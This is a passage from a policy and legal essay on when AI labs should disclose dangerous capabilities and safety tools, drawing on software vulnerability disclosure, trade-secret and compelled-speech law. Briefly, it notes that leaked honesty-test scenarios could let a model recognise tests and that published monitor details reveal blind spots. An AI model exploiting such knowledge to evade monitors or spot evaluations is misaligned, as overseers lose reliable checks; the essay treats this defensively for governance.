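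Drug trials also depend on volunteers, who accept some risk partly so that other people can benefit from what doctors learn. A company that buries the result wastes that risk. Most AI safety tests have no volunteers, so this argument for disclosure mostly doesn't carry over, although other people are still in danger if labs rely on a monitor that doesn't work. Unregistered AI tests would also be harder to discover, because a test on a lab's own computers may have no outside witnesses, while doctors, hospitals and patients all know that a drug trial took place. An AI registry would therefore depend much more on whistleblowers or inspections.

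On the other hand, an AI regulator would have far fewer companies to watch, perhaps five or ten frontier labs. The FDA was chasing more than 2,200 companies and researchers in one month. An AI regulator's staff could read every registry entry and call a lab the day a result was late. Many of the enforcement problems in medicine come from the number of trials and the difficulty of working out which ones the law covers. A small registry with a simple rule for when labs must report could avoid most of these problems.

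Publishing a failure is also more dangerous for some AI tools than for drugs. A criminal could exploit a monitor's blind spot after reading about it, whereas learning that an antidepressant doesn't work would be no use to him. A fixed deadline like medicine's could therefore do harm if it fell before the lab had corrected the problem.

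## What software vulnerability disclosure shows about timing and misuse

Security researchers have long had to decide when to announce an unfixed vulnerability. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can exploit, for example to steal data or take over a computer. Announcing it lets users protect themselves and pushes the maker to act, but it also shows attackers where to look. Researchers usually compromise by telling the maker first and the public later, by a date they set in advance. This works because the maker can usually fix the flaw. An AI lab often can't fix a dangerous ability in the same way, so only some of the lessons apply to AI.

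### From private report to publication

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University, has handled vulnerability reports since 1988. CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the process as repeatedly asking what to do with the information and who else to tell, until the answers are "nothing" and "no one". A typical case has four steps:

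1. A researcher privately reports the flaw to the vendor, meaning the company or volunteer project that makes the software.
2. During an embargo, the vendor confirms the flaw and writes a fix, called a patch, while the researcher keeps quiet.
3. The vendor releases the patch and users install it.
4. The researcher publishes the technical details.

A researcher who needs help disclosing a vulnerability can go to CERT/CC, which tries to verify the report and then contacts the vendor (CERT/CC, *An Overview of the Coordination Process*). Willis (2025), of Google's security research team Project Zero, points out that a vendor may finish a patch long before it reaches users, because other companies build the vendor's software into their own products and have to pass the patch on.

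Without a deadline, a vendor could ask for a flaw to be kept secret indefinitely. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets public disclosure at 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, or later if the fix requires a change to a technical standard. It considers 45 days already hard for a large organisation to meet and doubts that a shorter limit would help. Before disclosure, it can tell anyone it trusts who could contribute to a solution, including vendors whose products aren't affected. It can also warn critical infrastructure sites that it thinks are at risk.

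From 2021, Project Zero gave vendors 90 days to release a patch and users another 30 days to install it. On 13 November 2026, it switched to the simpler rule announced in *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026). It now publishes 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. The limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The table shows when Project Zero would publish under each rule, using two examples from its *90+30 policy* and one added example with a faster vendor.

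| Vendor releases patch | Old rule | Now | From February 2027 | From January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Day 50 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 83 | Day 113 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |

For now, a vendor that patches quickly gets more time before publication than it used to, unless it asks Project Zero to publish sooner. But from 2028, if a vendor takes 47 days to patch a flaw, Project Zero will publish the details 17 days before the patch is ready.

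Researchers can disclose that a flaw exists while keeping its details under embargo. In July 2025 Project Zero began announcing, within a week of reporting a flaw, which vendor and product were affected and when the deadline would expire. Its *Reporting Transparency* page lists, for example, a flaw in Apple's macOS Frameworks reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings about the change. The notice puts pressure on the vendor, but it also tells attackers which product to examine, which is more useful to them if they have an AI system that can search the product quickly.

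### When governments hear first

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

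These reports go to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also tell affected users and, where necessary, explain how they can protect themselves. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act doesn't make manufacturers report flaws that nobody has exploited. Under a similar rule for AI, a regulator would learn of a dangerous capability only after someone had misused it. But collecting reports of unpatched flaws also carries risks. In October 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the law, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that spies could steal the reports or governments could use the flaws themselves. The final text lets the national team that receives a report delay passing it to other countries if there is a good security reason.

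The United States has a formal procedure for deciding whether the government should keep a software flaw secret. Its intelligence agencies can use an unknown flaw to spy on foreign targets, but the same flaw leaves American users open to attack. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017, an agency that finds a flaw submits it with a recommendation to a secretariat at the National Security Agency (NSA). The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day, and they have five business days to say whether they agree with the recommendation.

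If they can't agree, a review board decides by consensus or, failing that, by majority vote. Its members include the CIA and the Defense Department, but also the Treasury and the Commerce Department. The board considers how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do, whether a patch would reach users, and how valuable the flaw is for intelligence. If the board chooses disclosure, the government normally tells the vendor within seven business days. If it chooses secrecy, it has to reconsider at least once a year.

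The charter says disclosure is in the national interest in the vast majority of cases. Outsiders can't check whether the board's decisions reflect this. The government reported disclosing 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, 10 of which it had reviewed in an earlier year, but it didn't say how many it kept. The charter also exempts some flaws covered by agreements with contractors or foreign governments.

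Keeping a software flaw secret can leave users exposed to attack. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before warning Microsoft in early 2017, after someone had stolen the agency's tool for exploiting it. Microsoft released a patch that March. In May, attackers used the stolen tool in the WannaCry ransomware, which spread around the world and disrupted British hospitals that hadn't installed the patch. A regulator that collects confidential reports on AI models would face the same risk of theft, and some parts of its government might rather use a dangerous capability than warn people about it.

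### How disclosure affects patches and attacks

Disclosure seems to make vendors release patches faster. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, two sources of vulnerability reports. It found that a vendor that hadn't yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given time if the flaw was public. If a vendor had a 1% chance of releasing a patch on any given day while the flaw was secret, it would take about 69 days to reach an even chance of a patch. If disclosure raised the daily chance to 2.5%, it would take about 27 days.

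A second dataset gave consistent results. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and patched more slowly when CERT/CC hadn't disclosed the flaw, so who makes the announcement may matter. Some of the effect could come from researchers choosing to publish when they know a patch is close.

The evidence on attacks is weaker. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) recorded traffic to 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users, so almost any traffic to them is suspicious. The recordings covered nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. The study matched this traffic to 328 randomly chosen vulnerabilities, some still secret, some public without a patch and some patched. Only 44 attracted any attacks.

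One of their methods compared how attacks on each group changed from one period to the next. Another was a regression that allowed for lasting differences between vulnerabilities. The table gives the results in attacks per computer per day, along with a corrected result for the first method.

| Method | Effect of publishing a secret flaw without a patch | Effect of patching a flaw that is already public |
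|---|---|---|
| Comparison of changes, as published | +0.74 | −0.48 |
| Comparison of changes, with the arithmetic corrected | +0.27 | +0.02 |
| Regression | +0.11 | +0.17 |

The published effects need correcting because they don't follow from the averages beside them. Attacks on public, unpatched flaws fell from 2.24 a day in the third period to 0.28 in the fourth, but the calculation treats this as a rise of 1.96. Fixing that and a few smaller slips removes the apparent benefit of patching. Most of the remaining effect of publication comes from a fall in attacks on secret flaws, from 2.38 a day to 0.11 after the first period. That fall is poor evidence about what publication does.

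Another model, which allows for the time since publication and patching, does find that patching a public flaw reduces attacks. But its estimated reduction of about 31 attacks a day is far larger than the average of 0.45 that public, unpatched flaws attracted. At most, the study supports the conclusion that publication probably leads to somewhat more attacks. Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation, and attackers in 2003 had no AI models to help them.

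A simpler finding, that attacks came sooner when a flaw was published with a patch, has held up better. The first attack came after an average of 16 days with a patch and 40 days without one. Arora and colleagues concluded that patches give attackers new information, since attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. They also cite an earlier theoretical paper by Arora, Telang and Xu, which found that neither permanent secrecy nor instant publication is best, and that a well-chosen deadline can push vendors to patch in time.

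### Why the deadlines are getting shorter

A long embargo made sense when an attacker was unlikely to find the same flaw within a few months. AI has made such rediscovery much more likely. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and attackers can use similar tools. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also reports that different people are finding the same flaws more often. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, the company will cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others.

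Suppose attackers have a 5% chance each month of finding a particular flaw on their own. They then have about a 14% chance of finding it during a 90-day embargo. If AI raises the monthly chance to 30%, they have about a 66% chance of finding it within 90 days, but a 30% chance in the first 30 days.

A shorter deadline protects users only if vendors meet it. If a vendor needs 90 days to fix a flaw, publishing on day 30 gives every attacker the details 60 days before the patch. If the flaw had stayed secret, there would have been a 34% chance that no attacker found it before the patch. Vendors raised this problem with Project Zero, which is why it is reducing the limit in stages. They also worried that companies would fix flaws with deadlines before more dangerous ones, or give up on deadlines they couldn't meet. Both could happen at AI labs too. A lab that has two weeks to report a minor change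 in its monitoring might put off work on a more serious weakness that it doesn't have to report.

Companies disagree about how long to wait after a patch comes out before publishing the details of the flaw. Silvanovich argues that waiting for users to install the patch no longer makes sense, because attackers can now work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately. Anthropic will still wait 30 days, down from 45. Waiting makes sense if some attackers need the published details to understand the flaw, but that group is probably shrinking.

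Finding flaws faster also creates more work for the people who fix them. *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026), a blog post from the software company Red Hat, argues that AI's speed can't replace a process that depends on people and trust. Anthropic says it will agree on a manageable pace with maintainers before sending them many reports, and will include a patch where possible. It has also let its own deadlines pass. Some serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier were still unpublished in November, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days.

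The US government has set up an AI-powered clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to coordinate work on software vulnerabilities. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts consider the government's promises overblown but think the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to patch first.

### Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it applied something like coordinated disclosure to a whole model. It told the public what the model could do and published test results, but gave access only to a group of launch partners. According to The Next Web, the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help, and had already identified thousands of serious flaws, some decades old. The limited release was meant to let defenders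 use the model to repair important software before attackers had anything as good.

The EU demanded access to Mythos for European cyber defence, and euro-area finance ministers discussed the model as a possible threat to financial stability, because it might find flaws in banks' systems. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give more organisations access. Meanwhile the NSA was using Mythos, although the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Intelligence agencies have an interest in having such a tool when others don't. That may be why the White House objected, but wider access would also have made theft and misuse more likely.

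The case for giving defenders a head start was good. Without the model, attackers could have used little of what they learned from the announcement, while software makers learned they needed to prepare for many more flaws. The announcement also let governments outside the United States ask for help. If Anthropic had given the model to its partners in secret, European officials might not have known to ask.

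However, a head start for some defenders can put others at more risk. When a partner patches a flaw that Mythos found, attackers can study the patch and attack anyone who hasn't installed it. A large bank may install it the same day, but a small hospital may take months. An organisation that maintains its own unusual software gets no patch unless someone with access to the model examines that software.

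The head start also had no fixed end. A vendor dealing with Project Zero knows its deadline. An organisation outside Anthropic's group couldn't know how long it had before a rival lab built a similar model, and that lab might not announce the model.

### What an embargo on a capability would wait for

No patch makes a capability harmless everywhere. A lab can add filters to its own model, but another lab's model may later have the same ability without those filters. So before the law allows a lab to delay disclosure, it has to be clear what should happen during the delay, which depends on the capability.

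If a model finds particular flaws in software, the lab can withhold the details of each flaw until a patch is ready, while still announcing the model's general ability. Existing disclosure deadlines work for this. CERT/CC's practice of warning critical infrastructure operators would also be useful, because a power company may need time to prepare for a wave of urgent updates.

Other capabilities call for defences outside the software industry. If a model can imitate anyone's voice, banks need to stop accepting voices as proof of identity. It might be reasonable to warn them privately a few weeks before public disclosure, but some banks will never be ready, so the delay needs a fixed limit. Public awareness is a large part of the defence against realistic fake images, as METR has argued, so delaying disclosure would mostly help people who already have the tool.

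The hardest case is a capability with no good outside defence, such as significant help with making a biological weapon. An embargo might last until the lab has restricted access and strengthened its filters. Silvanovich notes that some software vendors now protect users by disabling part of a program while they work on a patch. A lab can similarly restrict an internal model, often within a day, by cutting off its internet access or letting fewer people use it. After that, keeping the capability secret for longer does little to reduce the danger from the model itself. The lab should still withhold details of which tasks the model completed and how, because these could help people who don't have the model. Legislators don't need those details to know that such a model exists.

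Project Zero's early notices suggest a way to make such delays harder to abuse. Within a week of finding a major new capability, a lab could publish the capability's general type, the date of the test and the date when it will release fuller results. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full report, which is a short code calculated from the text. The code reveals nothing useful about a long report but changes completely if anyone edits the text. When the report comes out, anyone can use the code to check that the lab hasn't rewritten it.

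Rivals would still learn from an early notice that the lab has made progress, and the notice might attract thieves. These risks are better reasons to keep the notice vague than to allow an indefinite delay, because the capability gap means the public may already be months behind.

### Which safety information is dangerous to publish

Safety tools need different treatment, because publishing information about them can either spread protection or weaken it. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between alignment methods, which shape how a model behaves, and safeguards, which catch particular violations by hostile users or misbehaving models. Describing an alignment method generally doesn't reveal a specific weakness. One of their examples is constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles. Someone who reads the principles learns what the lab wants the model to do, but not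 how to make it do something else. But details of a safeguard, such as a monitor or filter, could reveal what it fails to detect.

The distinction is a good starting point but doesn't settle every case. Suppose a lab trains a model to be honest and then tests it in staged situations where it could gain by lying. The training method may be safe to publish, but if the exact test scenarios appear online, a later model could learn them from its training data and recognise the test. Some tools also belong in both groups. If a lab uses its sabotage monitor's scores to train a model, a full description of the training would also describe the monitor.

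What matters is how much an adversary could do with each piece of information, and whether a delay would change that.

| Information | Use to an attacker | What a delay could wait for |
|---|---|---|
| General description of an alignment method | Usually little | Nothing |
| Exact scenarios used to test a model's honesty | Could help a model recognise the test | The lab to retire the scenarios |
| That a safeguard exists, and roughly how often it works | Usually little | The lab to switch it on, if it is off |
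| The particular signs a monitor looks for | High while the monitor is in use | The lab to replace the monitor |
| A newly found weakness in a safeguard | High until labs fix it | Fixes at all affected labs |
| A failed test of a tool that nobody uses | Little, unless other tools share the weakness | A check of similar tools that are in use |

A weakness in a safeguard is the closest match to a software vulnerability, because a lab can often fix it. Government testers followed the first steps of coordinated disclosure when they reported weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's filters to the companies. A lab that finds a weakness in its own monitor could warn its rivals, whose monitors may share it.

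The labs would need someone to coordinate this, as CERT/CC does when a flaw affects several vendors. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is one candidate, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI all let it test their models before release. It can't force labs to fix anything. CERT/CC can't force vendors to either, and relies on its reputation and on publishing flaws after 45 days. The center would need a similar deadline, or labs could ignore it.

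That deadline might have to be longer than 30 days. A lab can change a filter quickly, but a weakness in the model itself may require retraining and retesting. One lab's fix may also fail on another lab's model. CERT/CC and Anthropic allow more time for software flaws that are unusually hard to fix, and Project Zero has made rare exceptions for hardware flaws. A coordinator could also grant extensions, provided it published the reason for each in general terms.

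Most unused safety tools don't need an embargo, because criminals gain little from learning about a watermark or an alignment method that isn't in use. A sabotage monitor that a lab has built but left off is an exception. The lab could have 30 days to switch it on before the public learns that it exists. If the lab refuses, publishing would help a dishonest employee, just as publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. Software researchers publish anyway because vendors would otherwise have less reason to hurry. For a monitor, it would be safer to tell a regulator the details at the start and, on day 30, tell the public only that the lab had missed a deadline to improve its safeguards.

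## How far the law lets a government override trade secrets

American governments have fairly wide power to make companies reveal secrets to officials, but less power to publish those secrets. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and a trade secret counts as property. The First Amendment restricts what the government can make a company say. Plain facts about what an AI model can do get relatively little protection from either amendment. A government would have more trouble forcing labs to publish their training methods or give opinions about risk.

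### What makes information a trade secret

In most states, information is a trade secret if it has economic value because others don't know it, and if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner can sue someone who steals it, but not a rival who discovers the same thing independently.

In *Philip Morris, Incorporated, et al. v. Thomas F. Reilly*, Judge Torruella (2002) describes how cigarette companies guard their recipes. Only a few people in each company know the whole formula for any brand, and suppliers sign confidentiality agreements and ship ingredients in packages that disguise the contents. A lab's training methods would easily qualify as trade secrets if the lab took similar care. A test score is less likely to qualify because a rival can't do much with it, although the news that an unreleased model exists may be valuable.

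A failed safety tool can also be a trade secret. Most states have adopted a model law whose official commentary gives expensive research proving that a process doesn't work as an example of a trade secret. New York hasn't, and its courts use an older definition that covers information a company uses in its business, so a tool that a lab built but never used might not qualify.

Publishing a trade secret destroys it, because the owner can no longer stop others from using it. An owner who shares the secret with a regulator keeps the property right only if the regulator has a duty to keep it confidential. Without that duty, the owner loses the right by handing the information over, even if the regulator never repeats it. A lab that volunteers details of an internal model to government testers therefore needs a promise of confidentiality first.

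### Pesticide safety data

The Supreme Court's main decision on trade secrets and compelled disclosure is *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984). The chemical company Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health, safety and environmental data to register its pesticides. It sued to stop the agency from publishing the data or using them to assess rivals' products.

The Court held that the Fifth Amendment protects such data if state law treats them as trade secrets. It decided whether publication would take Monsanto's property by looking at what federal law guaranteed when the company submitted the data.

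| Date of submission | What the law said | Would publication be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 to 1972 | Nothing about keeping the data confidential | No |
| 1972 to 1978 | The EPA could not disclose trade secrets | Yes, and the government would have to pay |
| After 1978 | Qualified people could request health and safety data, even if secret | No |

The Trade Secrets Act, a general federal law, already restricted leaks by officials before 1972. But ELR's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* explains that the Court did not treat the Act as a guarantee that the agency would keep Monsanto's data confidential.

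The 1978 rules still protected manufacturing processes and some details of inactive ingredients, unless disclosure was needed to prevent an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. They also let rivals rely on a company's data for 15 years if they paid the company. A similar payment would give labs less reason to wait for each other to build safety tools. In the earlier example of a $10 million monitor, a $5 million payment from the rival would leave the builder $3 million ahead instead of $2 million behind.

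SB 53 exempts labs' summaries of internal risks from California's public-records law, much like the promise of confidentiality Monsanto had between 1972 and 1978. Under *Monsanto*, if the legislature later decided to publish summaries the state already held, labs could probably demand compensation for any trade secrets in them. The state would face less legal risk if it changed the rule first and published only summaries submitted afterward, so a state that may want to publish such information should say so before collecting it.

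### Cigarette ingredients

A 1996 Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to report the added ingredients in each brand, in order of quantity. The state would publish the information if it had a reasonable scientific basis for concluding that doing so "could reduce risks to public health". The companies had analysed the chemistry of each other's cigarettes but had not managed to recreate the recipes. They argued that also having a rival's ingredient list would make this much easier, and Massachusetts didn't dispute it.

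In 2002 the federal appeals court in Boston ruled against the state by two judges to one. Judge Torruella considered the companies' reasonable expectations, the economic damage and the character of the government's action. The companies had some reason to expect secrecy, and brands such as Marlboro were worth billions of dollars, but these points alone might not have been enough. The state's power to destroy the secrets completely for the mere possibility of a health benefit was decisive for him. Full lists might not help smokers much, because a dangerous additive could appear halfway down, where they could miss it.

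Judge Selya reached the same result with a shorter argument. He reasoned that if a company reasonably expects its secret to stay secret, the government takes property by publishing it and has to pay, however good its reasons are. Judge Lipez dissented, because Massachusetts might choose to publish only the harmful ingredients, and the companies could challenge a broader disclosure if the state ever proposed one.

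Torruella and Lipez thought narrower disclosure was much easier to defend. Texas already collected full ingredient lists but kept trade secrets confidential. Minnesota required companies to report their use of five substances, including arsenic and lead, and published the answers. The tobacco companies complied with both laws without complaint.

Making a lab publish its complete training recipe would be like making a manufacturer publish its full ingredient list. Making it disclose a dangerous capability is more like making a manufacturer disclose that its product contains arsenic, since people can learn about the hazard without learning how to make the product. In a 1919 case about syrup labels, the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer has no constitutional right to sell goods without giving buyers "fair information" about them. That supports disclosure about models on sale, but an internal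 model has no buyers.

A state could ask a lab whether it has a sabotage monitor and how often the monitor works with fairly little legal risk. Making the lab publish the monitor's design would be riskier if the design has commercial value. A shelved tool earns the lab nothing, so the economic damage from publication would usually be small, which would help the state under Torruella's approach. Under Selya's approach, publication could still be a taking, but the compensation would also be small.

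Monsanto received a registration and, for new ingredients, a period of exclusive use in return for its data. Torruella held that permission to sell an ordinary legal product isn't a comparable benefit, so Massachusetts couldn't make tobacco companies give up their secrets in exchange for it. AI labs don't need a licence to sell models, so their position is closer to the tobacco companies' and they have a stronger claim to keep their secrets than Monsanto did.

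The Supreme Court gave states a possible argument in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). It agreed that selling raisins isn't a special benefit from the government, but described *Monsanto*, which involved pesticides, as a case about hazardous substances and information on their hazards. A state could argue that a model capable of serious cyberattacks is also hazardous, so *Monsanto* is the closer precedent.

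The Massachusetts decision is also a limited precedent. It binds federal courts only in four New England states and Puerto Rico, and the two judges in the majority disagreed about the reasoning. But the law may be moving towards Selya's view. The value of a trade secret lies in the owner's right to exclude others, and the law professor Kapczynski warns that a recent takings case suggests any interference with that right is automatically a taking.

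A legislature could reduce the risk by setting a higher standard than "could". The federal law on toxic chemicals, for example, lets the EPA reveal confidential information when necessary to protect people from an unreasonable risk. A government can also usually go ahead with a taking and pay for it afterwards. Massachusetts failed to argue that the companies should sue for money instead of asking the court to block the law.

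### Facts and opinions about risk

Even if a fact isn't a trade secret, a company may object to having to state it. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts use for compelled speech. The outcome often depends on which test the court applies.

| Test | Typical use | What the government has to show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial statements about a product or service | A reasonable connection to a substantial public interest, without an undue burden |
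| *Central Hudson* | Other commercial speech | The rule directly serves a substantial interest and demands no more than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other compelled speech | The rule is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest |

*Zauderer* (1985) concerned a lawyer whose advertisement said that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require the missing information. Courts have since applied the *Zauderer* test to cigarette warnings and country-of-origin labels on meat.

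The Supreme Court gave companies a stronger argument in 2018, when it struck down a California law that made crisis pregnancy centres post notices about their services. In that case, *NIFLA v. Becerra*, the Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because *Zauderer* covers only "uncontroversial" information and abortion is controversial. Lower courts have extended this reasoning beyond politics, blocking cancer warnings about glyphosate, a weedkiller, and acrylamide, a chemical found in some foods, because scientists disagreed about the risk.

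In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, blocked a California law that required social media companies to report how they dealt with categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The judges suggested that the state could require companies to disclose their existing moderation policies, but could not make them take positions on contested subjects in categories chosen by the state.

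A lab states a fact when it reports that its model completed 30 of 50 staged cyberattacks, but whether the model poses a catastrophic risk is a judgement, and experts disagree about such risks much more than about glyphosate. SB 53 has a partial defence because each lab writes its own safety framework and reports what it found under it, which is fairly close to disclosing an existing policy. But the state defines catastrophic risk, so a lab could still object to having to use the government's terms.

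Keeping the reports confidential may not solve the problem. In another 2024 case, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online companies assess the risks their services pose to children. The assessments would have gone to the attorney general on request and stayed out of public records. The court objected that the law required companies to "opine" on harmful content.

Test results, cost estimates and customer surveys on an unused safety tool are facts or existing records. Asking the lab whether leaving the tool off was responsible would be much harder to defend.

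### xAI's case against California

The first major test of these rules for AI is in court. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, covering 12 topics such as its sources, its size and when they collected it. Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued over the law on 29 December 2025, three days before the first summaries were due.

xAI argues that California's training data law compels it to speak, is too vague, and takes its trade secrets. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI later argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replied that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would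 have to publish.

On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training-transparency law while xAI's case against it continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him as saying that xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. California wanted him to apply the more lenient *Zauderer* test, but he applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has used *Zauderer* only for misleading advertising. He said it was too early to tell whether the law requires more than necessary and warned that xAI might still win.

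Bernal's reasoning could make laws about internal models harder to defend. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help the public compare AI models on the market. Nobody can buy an internal model or an unused safety tool, so a court might decide that reports about them aren't commercial speech and apply strict scrutiny. A state would then have a stronger case if it argued that the reports protect people from accidents and theft, rather than that they help customers choose.

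The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remains in force. The appeal is only about whether to suspend the law for now, so a loss for California wouldn't necessarily settle whether the law is constitutional.

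A broad ruling could still affect much more than training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that it would undermine SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A ruling based on trade secrets or vagueness would probably threaten them less. The campaigners who oppose the suit expect xAI to lose. The brief described on Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) page asks the court to apply a relaxed test to laws that require accurate information about commercial products. That test would protect laws that require facts more than laws that require opinions about danger.

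### What labs can remove, and what they must say about it

Current AI laws avoid much of the conflict over trade secrets by letting labs redact what they publish. Under SB 53, a lab can remove text to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that the lab must give its reason for each redaction where possible and keep the unredacted text for five years.

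A useful notice might read, "We removed two paragraphs on computing power because they contain trade secrets." Readers would learn what kind of information was missing, and the attorney general could seek the original in an investigation. But the words "where possible" allow vaguer notices, and nobody has to approve a redaction before publication. The rule also applies only to documents the law requires labs to publish, so it doesn't cover unused safety tools.

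California's Office of Emergency Services must also limit access to reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know. It can pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. The provision that allows this sharing doesn't mention the summaries of risks from internal use, so legislators may have trouble getting them.

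From January 2027, the office must publish a yearly report on incidents, with the information anonymized and aggregated and anything that would compromise trade secrets left out. Because there are so few large labs, the office may have to leave out much more to keep the labs anonymous.

New York's RAISE Act largely follows SB 53's approach to redaction. The state's Freedom of Information Law also lets agencies withhold trade secrets and commercial information whose release would substantially harm a company's competitive position. An agency could therefore refuse a request for a lab's training details fairly easily, but would need a better reason to withhold a bare statement that the lab has an unused monitor.

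In the EU, companies that follow the Code of Practice can remove sensitive commercial information from the summaries they publish, as well as details that would weaken their safeguards if made public. The Code doesn't require them to tell the public what they removed. The AI Office receives much more, but Article 78 of the AI Act requires it to protect trade secrets. If releasing the documents would harm the company's commercial interests, someone who requests them under the EU's general access rules would have to show an overriding public interest.

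### When an unused tool becomes evidence

A lab that keeps a safety tool secret from regulators may still have to reveal it in a lawsuit. In much of the United States, a product is defective if its maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk with a reasonable alternative design and if leaving out that design made the product unreasonably dangerous. An injured person normally has to show that a safer design was practical, which is much easier if the company had already built and tested one.

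American courts haven't settled whether an AI model counts as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims to proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company. If an internal model broke into another company's systems, the victim would be more likely to sue the lab for negligence than for product liability, but a working monitor that the lab hadn't turned on would matter in a negligence case too.

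The threat of a lawsuit can make a lab use a safety tool or make it avoid learning that the tool works. Suppose a monitor costs $3 million a year to run and would prevent an accident that has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost the lab $200 million in damages. The monitor would save the lab an average of $2 million a year, which is less than it costs, so the lab leaves it off. If proof that the lab had a working monitor would raise the damages to $500 million, running it would save an average of $5 million a year, which is more than it costs. But the lab could avoid the extra damages more cheaply by never running the final test of the monitor, or by keeping very few written records.

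The cigarette company Liggett did something similar. In the 1970s its researchers found that adding palladium and magnesium nitrate to tobacco greatly reduced the tumours its tar caused on the skin of mice. Liggett never sold the resulting cigarette. James Mold, who helped lead the research, testified in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group*, a lawsuit over a smoker's death that went to trial in 1988. He said the company feared that selling a safer cigarette would amount to admitting that its other brands were dangerous, and that lawyers attended meetings about the project and collected the notes afterwards. Liggett disputed that the results in mice showed the cigarette would be safer for people.

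The claim that Liggett had shelved a safer cigarette never reached the jury. Cipollone had switched to other companies' brands in 1968, before Liggett had a version ready to sell. Jurors awarded her husband $400,000 on other grounds, but an appeals court later overturned the award. People harmed by an AI model would face a similar difficulty, since they would have to show that the unused tool was ready in time and would have prevented their injury.

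American rules of evidence encourage companies to fix problems after an accident. In federal court, an injured person generally can't use those fixes to prove that the original product was defective. This protection doesn't cover a tool that was ready before the accident, so a lab with a finished but unused monitor has a good reason to turn it on early.

European courts will soon have stronger powers to uncover such tools. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a court can order a company to produce relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, and can presume the product was defective if the company refuses.

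A law requiring labs to report successful tests would create a dated record that their lawyers couldn't prevent. Labs might then avoid the tests, so Kolt and colleagues' proposal to protect them from liability for what they report has some appeal. But full protection would remove much of the pressure to use a tool that works. A narrower rule could keep the report out of court while letting injured people prove the same facts from the lab's other records.

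## Whether outsiders can check what labs report

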